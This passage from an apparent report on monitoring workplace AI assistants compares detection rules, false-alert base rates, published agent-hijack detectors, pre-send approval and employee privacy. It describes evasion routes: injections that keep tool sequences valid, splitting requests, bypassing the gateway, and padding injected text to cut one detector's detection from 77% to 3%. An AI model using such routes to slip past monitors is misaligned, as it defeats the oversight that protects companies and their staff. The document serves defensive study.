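Mishra and Sharad give a similar example, in which an agent writes a sales memo and posts it in a restricted finance channel. The four-part combination doesn't include the audience, so it can't distinguish that post from one in a channel that everyone reads. Their record format has optional fields for the audience and for whether an action crosses the company's boundary. A company should add both to the check.

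Mishra and Sharad's outline checks for an approval after the new action. Taken literally, it could flag an email that Dana approved before the assistant sent it, so a company should also accept approvals given before the action.

#### Blind spots

The drift check may not detect access to the "Salary review" email. If the email has no sensitivity label, reading it produces the same combination as reading an invoice email (mail, read, message, no label). A prompt injection could also direct the agent to another contract of the same type without producing a new combination.

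*AgentSentry* (2026) found a related weakness in two other systems that monitor agents' behaviour. Most of the attacks these systems still missed used injected instructions that kept the tools, inputs and overall sequence valid. The paper also notes that legitimate tasks can take uncommon paths, which makes harmful changes harder to recognise.

A person who knows about the check can try to evade it by splitting the work into small requests. Mishra and Sharad describe someone who reads ten sensitive documents in ten separate requests and shares them in an eleventh. To catch this, the company can add up each person's activity or look for an unusual number of short requests. The check also doesn't cover an assistant that bypasses the gateway.

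Mishra and Sharad didn't measure how often the check is right. They intend it to select cases for review, not to establish that an injection occurred.

A simpler rule from the same paper needs no baseline. It raises an alert when a single request includes both reading a highly sensitive item and sharing something externally. It would miss the internal Slack post, but it should produce fewer alerts than a rule that flags every new action.

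### How the designs compare

| Event | First-seen rule | Volume rule | Content and injection flags | Drift check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved assistant connects | Often | Only if it reads a lot | Rarely | No, if it bypasses the gateway |
| Approved assistant opens "Salary review" | No | No | If the email has a label | If the label or type is new |
| Injection sends the contract outside | No | No | If the detector recognises it | If external sharing is new and unapproved |
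| Intruder uses Copilot to collect 200 files | If the rule covers Copilot and the network is new | Yes, if it counts items | If the files have labels | Not unless Microsoft adds delegation records |

If Dana herself misused an approved assistant, the first-seen rule would find nothing new. The volume rule might detect her, but an analyst would still have to find out whether she had a good reason for reading so much.

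### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts when unwanted access is rare. Suppose a company's assistants handle 100,000 interactions a day, 5 of them unwanted. The two rules below are also hypothetical.

share of alerts that are real = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

| | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted interactions detected | 80% | 60% |
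| Harmless interactions flagged | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| True alerts a day | 4 | 3 |
| False alerts a day | About 200 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2% | 23% |
| Analysts' time, at 10 minutes an alert | 34 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes |

The strict rule misses one more unwanted interaction a day but saves almost 32 hours of work. It is probably better for a small team, because analysts who dismiss 98% of alerts may start to dismiss real ones too. A company that expects severe harm from each missed case might still choose the broad rule.

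The false-alarm rate matters so much because almost all of the 100,000 interactions are harmless. The strict rule could flag only 3 harmless interactions a day, a rate of 0.003%, if half of its alerts were to be real.

### Measured detection performance

Little published evidence shows how well these designs work on real company email and files. Elastic's rule pages give no detection or false-alarm rates. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described here use simulated tasks, recorded benchmark sessions or small laboratory tests.

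The most useful evidence on rare attacks comes from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), which first examines eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that mixed harmless and harmful activity, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. The estimated share for *TraceAegis* (2025), which looks for abnormal behaviour in agents' records, is about half. Such a test can make a detector seem far more useful than it would be in a company where attacks are rare.

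Abbasi and colleagues calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks. They used AgentDojo and AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
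|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tools and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Model of the sequence of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, the statistical model would find about 15 of the attacks and raise 188 false alerts. It still scores well on a common measure, ranking an attacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time.

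A 2% attack rate is 400 times the rate in the invented company. If AlignmentCheck with Claude performed the same there as it did on AgentDojo, it would detect about 4 of the 5 unwanted interactions and raise roughly 3,800 false alerts a day.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. One had been almost perfect on AgentDrift because it had learned quirks of the data, such as the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either data set, ranked sessions well on both and did better on AgentDojo than on AgentDrift.

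Attackers may also be able to influence the clues. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the statistical model's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer injections would still fool the agents.

Smaller studies can't show whether false alarms are rare enough. *AgentSpy* (2026) tested a monitor on programming agents that received malicious instructions in files. The monitor detected 14 of the 18 harmful actions that the agents carried out, and it raised no alerts in 32 runs without a harmful action. However, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alerts in 32 harmless runs. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

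*AgentTracer* (2026) uses a more realistic mix, with about 3,000 normal tool calls for each call in an attack. A company can test a new rule in a similar way by running it on a month of its own records without sending alerts to analysts. It can add a few staged attacks to measure how many the rule detects, then review a sample of the alerts to estimate how many are false.

### Alerts afterwards or approval beforehand

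An alert can limit the damage from an email the assistant shouldn't have sent, but it can't retrieve the email. By the time an analyst withdraws the assistant's access, a supplier's terms may already have reached an outside address. If the assistant has to ask the user before it sends anything, the user has a chance to notice the wrong recipient.

Requiring approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, such as external emails, shared links and deletions, but would be impractical for every read. An approval also provides the record needed for the drift check, if the company logs what Dana saw and when she agreed.

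Suppose the company's 100,000 daily interactions come from 5,000 employees, and 2,000 of those interactions would send something outside the company. If each approval takes 15 seconds, employees spend a little over 8 hours on approvals in total, an average of 6 seconds each. That is much less than the 34 hours analysts would spend on the broad rule's alerts. If the assistant also asked before every search and every email it opened, approvals would take much more time, and Dana would probably start approving requests without reading them.

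Automatic blocking has its own costs because one false alarm can stop a whole task. In Liu's test on AgentDojo, a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless results, which would have stopped 69% of tasks. PIGuard would have stopped 60%. Horizon-Labs would have stopped none, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. The effect grows with the number of steps:

chance of a stopped task = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)ⁿ

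Here, n is the number of results the detector checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per result and seven results, about 7% of harmless tasks would stop if the errors are independent.

Requiring Dana's approval does not protect the data if she is misusing the assistant herself, and an intruder with access to her session could also approve the request. For highly sensitive files, a company could require a second person's approval. It would still need alerts for bulk reading, because an intruder can learn a document's contents without using the assistant to send it anywhere.

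### Employee privacy

Reading employees' prompts is a form of surveillance. People may ask an assistant about an illness, a complaint against a manager or a job application without expecting a security analyst to read it. Splunk says Microsoft keeps prompt text out of the general audit log for this reason. Splunk adds that an intruder who took over an administrator's account could otherwise search everyone's prompts for company secrets.

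Much of the monitoring described here works without reading prompts. First-seen rules, volume rules and the drift check use metadata, such as the application, the time and the type of file. Canale and Soulis's program doesn't read content either. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge, so the monitoring isn't secret.

Metadata without content is enough for routine detection, but it can be revealing too. A file name or a subject line such as "Salary review" may disclose as much as a prompt. Metadata also can't always show whether an action was unwanted. AlignmentCheck needs the user's request to judge an action, and an analyst may need the conversation to tell an injected instruction from a legitimate one.

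A reasonable compromise is to run rules on metadata and open a conversation only after an alert. False alarms can then compromise privacy as well as take up analysts' time. If analysts opened the conversation behind every alert, the broad rule would expose about 200 harmless conversations a day and the strict rule about 10. Analysts can open fewer of these by checking the application, recipient and file label first. The company can also limit who may open conversations and log each time someone does.

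Data-protection authorities generally accept workplace monitoring within limits. 2023 guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means and tell workers what they monitor and why. Employers must also assess the impact before they begin monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to workers. A 2017 joint opinion by European authorities gives prevention more weight than detection, which supports asking employees before an assistant sends a file outside the company instead of routinely reading what they type. Neither document specifically addresses AI assistants, and employment law differs between countries, so a company should get local legal advice before it collects prompts.
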